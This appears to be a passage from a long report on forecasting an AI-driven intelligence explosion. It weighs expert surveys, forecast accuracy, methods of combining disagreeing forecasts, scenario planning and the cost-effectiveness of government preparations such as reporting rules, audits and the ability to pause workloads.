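Redaction weakens even this kind of evidence. If there is a 10% chance that evaluators would report continued acceleration that hadn't happened, the report becomes 55% likely with a strong loop and 19% likely without one. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to about 2.9, so this reader's probability of a strong loop rises from 30% to 55%, rather than to the 68% it would reach if the underlying data were published.

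Some public evidence doesn't rely on the companies. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR *Notes*, August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Nobody can redact such records, but records that end in August miss the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in the autumn. They are also a better guide to how useful AI is than to whether the loop works, because AI could find thousands of software flaws without making the next model any easier to build.

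Pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, is closer to the loop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026. Anthropic published its own on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both companies were looking for a measure they could use to limit the pace of development. But loss can fall because of either better software or more computing power, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

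The table lists the observations that would help most to tell a strong loop from a weak one.

| Observation | What would favour a strong loop | Public in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | The pace keeps rising after the first doubling | Yes for released models; METR's assessment adds internal ones |
| Software efficiency on fixed compute | Each doubling takes less time than the last | No, Anthropic redacted METR's estimates |
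| Pretraining loss | It falls faster without faster growth in compute | The loss is, but reliable compute figures are scarce |
| Research led by AI | AI chooses experiments as well as the best staff do | Partly, in Anthropic's own figures |
| Bottlenecks | More AI labour helps even without more experiments | No, Anthropic redacted the details |
| Discoveries outside AI companies | Their rate keeps rising, especially for algorithms | Yes, but this is weak evidence about the loop |

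Capability scores are the easiest of these to follow, but they may not give a clear answer for a long time. After a year of data, METR's interval for the speed-up still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure rose from 1.9 to 2.4 over the next year, it would still be inside that interval, and readers could not be sure it had changed. Software efficiency on fixed compute would be a more direct test, and Anthropic could publish its yearly growth rate without revealing the methods behind it.

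## How much weight expert disagreement should carry

Until companies publish figures like that growth rate, few readers can judge the loop for themselves, and many will want to know what experts think. Experts disagree widely, so readers have to decide how much these conflicting forecasts should change their own.

### A monthly panel of experts

The most systematic record of expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers whom governments would probably consult. The institute also surveys members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in scored tournaments have been unusually accurate.

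Panellists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, explain their reasoning in writing, and earn more if their forecasts are accurate. Few earlier surveys of AI experts rewarded accuracy. But the answers are fairly quick judgements. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had 18 questions in total, or about seven minutes per question.

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For example, if one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years, then each expert's own variance is 100. The disagreement adds another 100 because each centre is ten years from the average. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14 years, so a reader who adopted only one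 expert's forecast would have a range about 30% too narrow. If the experts settled their disagreement, the standard deviation would still be ten years.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

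Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts seem to expect AGI sooner than they did. Multiplying their conditional figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s.

That is far from Kokotajlo's 2027, but the milestones are different. An AI that had taken over AI research would not meet LEAP's definition if it were still bad at accounting, and panellists might take years to agree that AGI had arrived. A footnote to the results also describes AGI more strictly, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so panellists may not all have had the same milestone in mind. The survey also closed on May 11, almost six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

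The panel's views were already changing by then. LEAP asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The next two surveys, both from the Forecasting Research Institute, covered catastrophes (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The benefits survey, which closed in July 2026, gave no new dates for AGI, but it includes forecasts of what would follow from rapid AI progress by 2030. In that case, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance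 of growth of at least 10%. So most of these experts doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly, which is a separate question from whether the loop works.

Reporting an early LEAP result, Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The critic titotal found that respondents had instead been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, had first noticed the issue.

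Two people with very different beliefs could both correctly answer 23% to that question. One might give rapid progress a 10% chance and expect 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happened and 17% if it didn't. Another might give it a 30% chance and expect 70% and 3% in those two cases.

The institute corrected its report. It had asked about the panel's future vote because it can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the answers probably mix several interpretations, and the 23% is weak evidence of how likely rapid progress is. The AGI question has less of this problem because respondents are asked for the probability that a majority will agree.

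### Forecasts about automated research

LEAP's dates for AGI don't show what panellists think about the loop. A pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to measuring this. METR (2025) reports that 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

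The participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. The superforecasters' change corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' ratio is only 1.03, which would make success at month-long research almost irrelevant to whether progress speeds up, and that is hard to believe. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed, but with only eight people, their medians with and without the assumption could also come from different individuals.

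If the superforecasters' answers are a guide, month-long research projects would be a good test for settling the dispute. AI companies could run this test now by lengthening the shadow evaluations.

Later evidence suggests that both groups' unconditional forecasts were too low. If the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 and the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic are both real, Anthropic has been progressing about 3.6 times as fast as the leading companies did before the first acceleration. That pace would have to last for two years to count, and index scores are only a rough guide to effective compute. Still, the probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 now looks much higher than 8%, and is probably higher than 20%. This forecast concerns only the pace of progress, which could triple without a self-sustaining loop.

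The two groups disagreed far more about what would happen to society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Most experts took such an acceleration to mean AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes anyway.

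The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar gap in its 2022 forecasting tournament, where superforecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and experts gave it 6%. They disagreed most about AI. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

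After weeks of discussion, neither the sceptics nor the worried group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group gave 40%. So much of their dispute was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harm. The dispute about the loop is also about how soon AI will become that powerful.

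New data may reduce disagreement more than discussion does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts related to a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. When respondents saw the trial results and one another's answers, the range of their biological risk forecasts narrowed notably. They saw both at about the same time, so the narrowing could be partly due to people copying the group.

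### How accurate the forecasters have been

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. In late 2025, experts in the LEAP survey forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

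This miss is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. A model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would get at least five right about one time in twenty, and companies test many models. But the question was about the best score, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky result.

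In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude. Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities'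 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are both correct.

A forecast of 60% by 2040 looks poorly timed if the event happened in the first year, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. If the risk were the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year. A forecast of 81% would imply about 10%, and one of 30% about 2%. The result therefore favours the more optimistic quarter of experts over the more pessimistic quarter by a factor of more than four, although both gave it a low probability.

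Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many such forecasts with what happened. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, by 2030, but AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

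In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

A broader test found less difference between the groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which suggests that neither group should be ignored. The questions also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics, so the result doesn't rule out a difference on AI alone.

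### What the misses say about the loop

This record may be only weak evidence that experts are also underestimating the loop. The institute chose the programming benchmark partly because it thought hard coding tasks could show whether AI was getting better at improving itself. But the shadow evaluations suggest that engineering is only part of the job, so we can't infer much about the rest from a programming score.

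The causes of the misses also matter. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how close a model with a very low score can be to a high one. On the usual curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake concerns the returns to research effort once AI does the research, so someone could correct both and still expect the loop to fade.

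So the record is a good reason to expect automated research earlier than LEAP's dates suggest, but only a weak reason to raise P(loop). The misses from 2026 are slightly stronger evidence for raising it than earlier ones, because AI may already have been speeding up research by then, but METR's direct measurement of the speed-up already covers most of that evidence.

LEAP's dates also shouldn't all be corrected by the same factor. Experts expected the FrontierMath score to take about five years, and it took about one. Shrinking the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 by that factor would put AGI in 2031. But forecasters were right that the economy would change slowly, and AGI as LEAP defines it has to do nearly every office job, which depends partly on cost and on data from other fields. The correction should be largest for tasks with checkable answers, where the misses were largest, and much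 smaller for anything that depends on the rest of the economy.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally good judges reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In an example from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each friend should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own.

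Adam Elga defended the equal-weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On this view, people should decide how much to trust someone before working through the disputed question, and then stick to that judgement if they disagree. Elga argued that the alternative is absurd, because someone who always trusted their own answer a little more could conclude, after many disagreements, that they were the better judge without ever checking who had been right.

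Thomas Kelly replied that the original evidence still counts. If one person judged the evidence correctly and the other made a mistake, averaging their beliefs makes the first person's belief worse. If both reasoned badly, averaging doesn't make either of them reasonable. On Kelly's view, a disagreement is one more piece of evidence, to be weighed with everything that bears directly on the question.

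Kelly's advice is hard to apply because people who have made a mistake usually feel just as sure as people who haven't. It works best when the reasoning can be inspected. For example, the model behind *AI 2027* wrongly left out diminishing returns to research effort, and a reader who had spotted this had no reason to move halfway towards the model's date. But nobody can point to a similar error on whether AI will soon develop good research judgement, so the equal-weight view is the better guide there.

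Elga accepted that the equal weight view seldom settles messy disputes, because the two sides also disagree about many related questions. People who expect the loop to work often also believe that benchmark scores are meaningful and that AI will easily learn research judgement. A sceptic who rejects all of this will not regard them as equally good judges, and they will think the same about the sceptic, so each side has an excuse to ignore the other.

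Christensen argues that people must judge someone's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the reasoning in dispute. For AI, the obvious candidate is a record of scored forecasts, which both sides can accept. LEAP plans to use such records to find out whether the best short-term forecasters also have distinctive long-term views. Until it does, nobody knows how well skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to predicting an intelligence explosion.

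### Two ways to average

Two forecasts given equal weight can still be combined in different ways. If one forecaster puts P(loop) at 60% and another at 10%, the simplest method is to average the two probabilities, which gives 35%.

The other common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecasters' odds are 1.5 and 0.111. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives their geometric mean,

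√(1.5 × 0.111) ≈ 0.41,

which is a probability of 29%.

The difference hardly matters at six percentage points, because P(loop) is already so uncertain, but it becomes large when one forecast is extreme. In the 2023 study, the two groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. An ordinary average of two forecasts can never fall below half of the higher one, however sure the sceptic is. With the geometric mean of odds, one extremely confident person can nearly decide the result, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

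One advantage of the geometric method is that the order of combining and updating doesn't matter if both forecasters see the same new evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio. For example, with a likelihood ratio of 4, forecasts of 60% and 10% become 86% and 31%. The geometric method gives 62% in either order, while the ordinary average gives 58% if the forecasters update first and 68% if their forecasts are combined first. The 68% is higher because updating the average also shifts weight towards the first forecaster, who had thought the evidence more likely.

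Whether to use the ordinary average or the geometric mean depends on why the two experts disagree. If one of them is probably wrong, say because of a bad model, new evidence should change how much to trust each expert, and the ordinary average is the better choice. If each has a reasonable view based on partial information, the geometric mean is often better. The ordinary average is also safer when an extreme forecast may rest on a flawed argument. This choice doesn't arise in the earlier calculation that combines dates with and without the loop, because the weights in that calculation are the probabilities of two different outcomes.

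Both methods always give a number between the two forecasts, and sometimes that is wrong. History alone might put P(loop) at about 5%. If two people each start there and find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, both will forecast 17%. The combined forecast should also be 17% if they found the same evidence, but 46% if their evidence was independent, because the ratios then multiply to 16. A reader therefore needs to know how people arrived at their forecasts to combine them properly.

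Adding forecasters doesn't always improve a combined forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. For a panel of people, this is a reason to give more weight to those with good records once enough questions have resolved. Murphy and colleagues note that until then a simple median does quite well in many settings.

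### How many independent opinions there are

Averages work well when people's errors cancel out. If the errors have a common cause, they don't, and a large panel may be worth only a few independent opinions. When every pair of experts has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* experts is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* at 339 and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.3. Doubling the panel would add almost nothing, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of the loop, but on FrontierMath the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all too low, so it is probably not small.

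Forecasts agree partly because forecasters share sources. Many rely on METR's time horizons, and several timeline models share some of their inputs. In November 2026, a number of people brought their dates forward after reading the same heavily redacted METR assessment. If ten people revise their forecasts because of one report, that is some evidence that the report is persuasive, but they have still added only one report to the evidence about AI. An error in METR's measurement would bias all ten forecasts in the same direction.

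People who already expect powerful AI soon may also be more likely to go into AI forecasting, which would skew surveys of the field. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students expect powerful AI soon, and half of them enter the field, compared with one in twenty of the rest. The field then has 50 people who expect powerful AI soon and 45 who don't. A survey of it would find a majority for a view that only 10% of the students held, even if nobody had learned anything about AI. Similarly, the author list on a paper like Chan and colleagues' can show that serious researchers worry about an intelligence explosion, but not what share of researchers do.

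LEAP reduces this problem by recruiting economists and computer scientists as well as people who work on AI policy. But only 280 of the 4,013 people on its expanded lists had completed at least one survey. LEAP also accepted recommendations from people it had invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people on the original lists, which barely changed the main results. Reweighting can correct for characteristics such as a person's field, but not for how interesting they find the future of AI.

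This kind of selection affects changes of mind less than it affects opinions. People joining a field because of a belief can explain why the belief is common there, but it can't easily explain why others have moved towards it. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact within nine months.

Financial interest can also push many forecasts in the same direction. If a chief executive who believes AGI is near would say so 90% of the time, and one who doubts it would say so 60% of the time, then hearing an executive say it raises the odds that they believe it by a factor of only 1.5. Ten executives with the same incentive would add less than ten times the evidence of one. Murphy and colleagues contrast company leaders' forecasts of human-level AI by 2026 to 2029 with the slower progress their panel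 expected.

However, the interest doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement within LEAP. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Company leaders have also done rather well in Todd's comparison, and their knowledge of unreleased models may have more than made up for the incentive to exaggerate. A reader who ignored their forecasts in early 2025 would have done worse than one who added a year to them.

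Sceptics can have financial interests too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the Forecasting Research Institute made superforecasters sound too bullish about when AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment maintains the list from which LEAP recruits superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to hope that human forecasters stay useful. But anyone can check its objection against the public report it criticises. Financial interest should reduce trust much more in claims readers can't check, such as how productive a company's staff have become, than in arguments they can.

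### When to move a forecast and when to widen it

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the loop works, the forecast is a single probability, so that is all expert disagreement can change. A reader at 30% who learns that good judges range from 10% to 60% may well stay at 30%, but should expect better evidence to move their estimate further when it arrives. A forecast of a date has both a central estimate and a range, and disagreement can change either.

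A forecaster's distribution for some milestone might centre on 2040, with a standard deviation of eight years, while two people the forecaster trusts equally have distributions of the same width centred on 2030 and 2050. Giving all three equal weight leaves the centre at 2040 but raises the standard deviation to about 11 years and the chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 from 11% to 20%. That increase could matter a great deal to someone making plans. If both of the others had centred on 2050, the median would move to about 2047.

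How far a reader should move therefore depends on the evidence behind the other forecasts as well as the direction of the disagreement. Seven more people forecasting 2050 would justify a larger move if they had separate evidence, but hardly any if they had all read the same essay. A reader should also move further towards people who know something the reader doesn't, such as METR's staff after they saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models. If everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently, the disagreement mostly shows that the evidence is hard to interpret, which is a reason to give a wider range.

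Patel's camp and Naam's both know the public benchmark trends and that ideas get harder to find. They disagree mostly about which matters more. Someone who has worked through the arguments and arrived at a P(loop) of about 30% has little reason to change that estimate just because Kokotajlo is above 50% and Erdil is at 10 to 20%, since their forecasts fall on either side of it.

Nearly all of LEAP's dates are later than those of the people who build timeline models, and most of its experts don't belong to that small group, so its dates deserve some weight in a forecast of the date. A quarter of the weight seems reasonable, because the panel set a demanding milestone for AGI, its members have repeatedly underestimated AI, and it gave those dates before the strongest evidence of acceleration appeared.

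In the earlier example, a forecaster with a 30% belief in the loop gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2035, which works out at roughly 60% by 2039. LEAP's figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If transformative AI and AGI arrived together, giving LEAP's panel a quarter of the weight would lower the 60% to 50% and move the median from 2035 to 2039. But AI could probably transform society before it met LEAP's definition of AGI, so the median should move less.

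None of this should change the forecaster's P(loop), because panellists could have chosen late dates for many reasons, including a shortage of training data in other fields or the cost of running AI. LEAP could separate doubts about the loop from these other reasons by asking for the AGI date twice, once assuming the loop works and once assuming it doesn't. If experts who disagree about the date gave similar answers to each other on each question, their disagreement would be about whether the loop works. If their answers still differed by decades, settling that question would not bring their dates much closer together.

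## Planning when the odds stay disputed

Forecasters may disagree about the self-improvement loop for years, and some preparations have to start before they agree. Scenario planning lets people make decisions without an agreed probability. Planners choose the few uncertainties that would most affect their decisions and describe a handful of internally consistent futures in which those uncertainties turn out differently. They test each plan against all the futures and list the signs that would show which one is arriving.

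### Scenarios at Shell

The best-known early user was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. From 1965 its managers relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who later developed Shell's scenarios with Edward Newland, thought such forecasts were dangerous because they were so often right. Wack (1985) explained in *Scenarios* that they work while the world changes little and fail during major shifts, when a company needs them most.

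An early trial in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's rules for the oil market, into four scenarios. These didn't help, because managers already knew that both uncertainties could go either way and so had nothing new to act on. Wack decided that planners first had to work out which apparent uncertainties were already settled. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people know that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Benares about a week later.

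The team looked for the equivalent for oil by studying what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than its government could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some in the ground. By 1973 the team treated a steep rise in the oil price as certain and only its date and size as unknown, and the rise came that autumn.

The team had also written a "three-miracles" scenario in which oil stayed plentiful. It required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers who were happy to use up their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Managers who expected business as usual could see how much they were assuming. Anyone who feels sure that the self-improvement loop will work can apply the same test, since the loop requires automated research, a high enough *r*, enough experiments and fast rounds, all at once.

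Harvard Business Review (2013) notes that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. Wack, who ran the programme, judged them by whether managers changed their plans, and after the 1972 scenarios no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres did. Anticipating the oil shock was also a single success, described by Wack himself, so it is better evidence that scenarios can help than that they usually do.

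### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a more quantitative method called robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and on Eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call uncertainty "deep" when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

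*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* argues that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. Its method uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy. A strategy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of these scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The computer searches for futures in which a promising strategy fails, and people use the failures to improve it. In the report's test case, sustainable development over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. Strategies that change as new information arrives did better.

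Lempert (2019) describes the aim of Robust Decision Making (RDM) as better decisions rather than better predictions. But the scenarios it uses still come from a model, and running one model a million times repeats its mistakes. For example, the AI Futures Model leaves out training delays, so every run of it does too.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. They rated the abilities a government would need in each scenario, then ranked them under several decision rules. One rule favoured abilities that help in most futures without backfiring, while another counted only those that are indispensable in the worst futures. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries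 ranked near the top under most rules.

If that result holds up, governments could agree on some preparations before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The result is very preliminary, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. It also changed under one rule, which counted only measures that decisively stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of AI systems rose to 32%.

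### Scenarios for advanced AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has published one of the most detailed accounts of how to build AI scenarios. Its team began in August 2024 with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, then cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how capable AI becomes. The remaining nine include whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, whether developers can align AI that is too advanced for people to check, and whether the United States and China enter an arms race.

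CFG treated each of nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible futures. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and after the comments it added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. The published version, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five main scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion.

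The combinations that planners discard matter as much as the factors they choose. CFG dropped every future with an arms race but no automated AI research because it judged that governments would not make AI a national security priority without such research. This judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and it is questionable, because two governments could start a race if they merely expected automated research to work. Mengesha and colleagues give a worse example from the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of preparations.

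CFG's nine factors also barely cover the dispute over the loop. One factor is whether AI can triple the speed of research, but none covers whether that speedup then causes further speedups. The team considered a factor for an extremely sudden takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but left it out because its main effect would be to make misaligned AI more likely. A planner worried mainly about the loop would need to add that factor, perhaps with a slower takeoff.

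The British government has its own set of AI scenarios, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first wrote in 2023. GO-Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, narrowed the 32 possible combinations to 13, and had experts vote for the final five. The work was about two years old when the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* came out in April 2025. The update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), uses six uncertainties and again ends with five scenarios. These assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them.

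The five futures cover the main views of the loop fairly well. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI does a large share of the research but meets diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short. Progress accelerates sharply only in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. GO-Science chose the futures for their contrasts and gave no likelihoods, so the absence of a sharp acceleration in four of the five doesn't mean that sceptics of the loop have an 80% chance of being right.

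Planners can also use what the scenarios have in common. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so that is close to a settled fact in Wack's sense. But AI scenarios go out of date quickly. At the slow end of the scale in GO-Science's June 2026 update, AI in 2030 still can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. By September 2026, OpenAI had an AI system's proof for a Millennium Prize problem.

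### The probability at which a preparation pays

Suppose a preparation costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20 if an intelligence explosion happened. If there is no explosion, the money is wasted. With *p* as the chance of an explosion, the preparation is worth making when *p* × 20 is more than 1, so when *p* is above 5%. In general, the threshold is

*p* > cost / loss averted.

A preparation that costs 8 and averts the same loss is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40%. The table shows the expected gain from each preparation for people whose estimates of P(loop) are at the bottom, middle and top of the range.

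| Chance of an explosion | Preparation costing 1 | Preparation costing 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | −6 |
| 30% | +5 | −2 |
| 60% | +11 | +4 |

Someone who puts the odds at 10% and someone who puts them at 60% should both make the cheap preparation, although the second expects to gain eleven times as much from it. They can do this without first settling their dispute about the loop, which matters only for the expensive preparation that the second should make and the first should not.

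The answer depends on how well the preparations work, and disagreement about that can matter more than disagreement about the odds. If each preparation averted only half the loss, the thresholds would double to 10% and 80%. The person at 10% would then only break even on the cheap preparation, and neither person should pay for the expensive one.

A government can also prepare an expensive measure now and use it only if a warning sign appears. Suppose that setting it up costs 1 and using it costs another 8. The sign appears 80% of the time if an explosion is coming and 10% of the time if not. The expected gain is then

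0.8 × *p* × (20 − 8) − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × 8 − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above about 17%. Preparing and waiting beats acting immediately until *p* reaches about 65%. So the person at 60% should also prefer to wait for the sign, and the person at 30%, who should refuse to act now, should pay for the option to act later.

The case for waiting depends on getting the sign in time. If acting after the sign averted a loss of only 10 instead of 20, waiting would never be the best choice. Someone below 40% should then do nothing, and someone above 40% should act at once. The speed of takeoff affects the choice of policy as well as the forecast, because a slow loop leaves time to respond and a very fast one may not.

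### Sorting the proposals

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to have better information about automated AI research, develop ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also consider an explosion far from certain. These positions are consistent if the measures are cheap enough. Chan and colleagues don't estimate what each proposal would cost, so any sorting by cost is a judgement.

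Standard reports are probably among the cheapest measures. AI companies would tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and what incidents their internal systems cause. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what to report. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help to estimate *r*. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want these figures, which could show that they are right.

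Audits cost more but can still be cheap compared with the possible loss. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could work inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises nuclear plants. War games and emergency plans mainly take officials' time. Using the example's numbers, someone as sceptical as Erdil, whose estimate is 10 to 20%, should support all of these measures. To limit the burden, governments could apply the stronger rules only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research or above some threshold of ability.

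A limit on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period would have far greater downsides, because any effective limit would delay useful products and medical research along with the dangers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favourite. Kokotajlo's odds could justify this kind of measure, but Erdil's could not.

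Some proposals are much less burdensome to prepare than to carry out. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, and tools for checking whether companies or countries are keeping to an agreement. A government could build these and hold off on using them, as in the example where it waits for a sign. Requiring outsiders to test each new system before a company uses it internally would impose a burden in between, since it could delay every model a little even if no intelligence explosion came.

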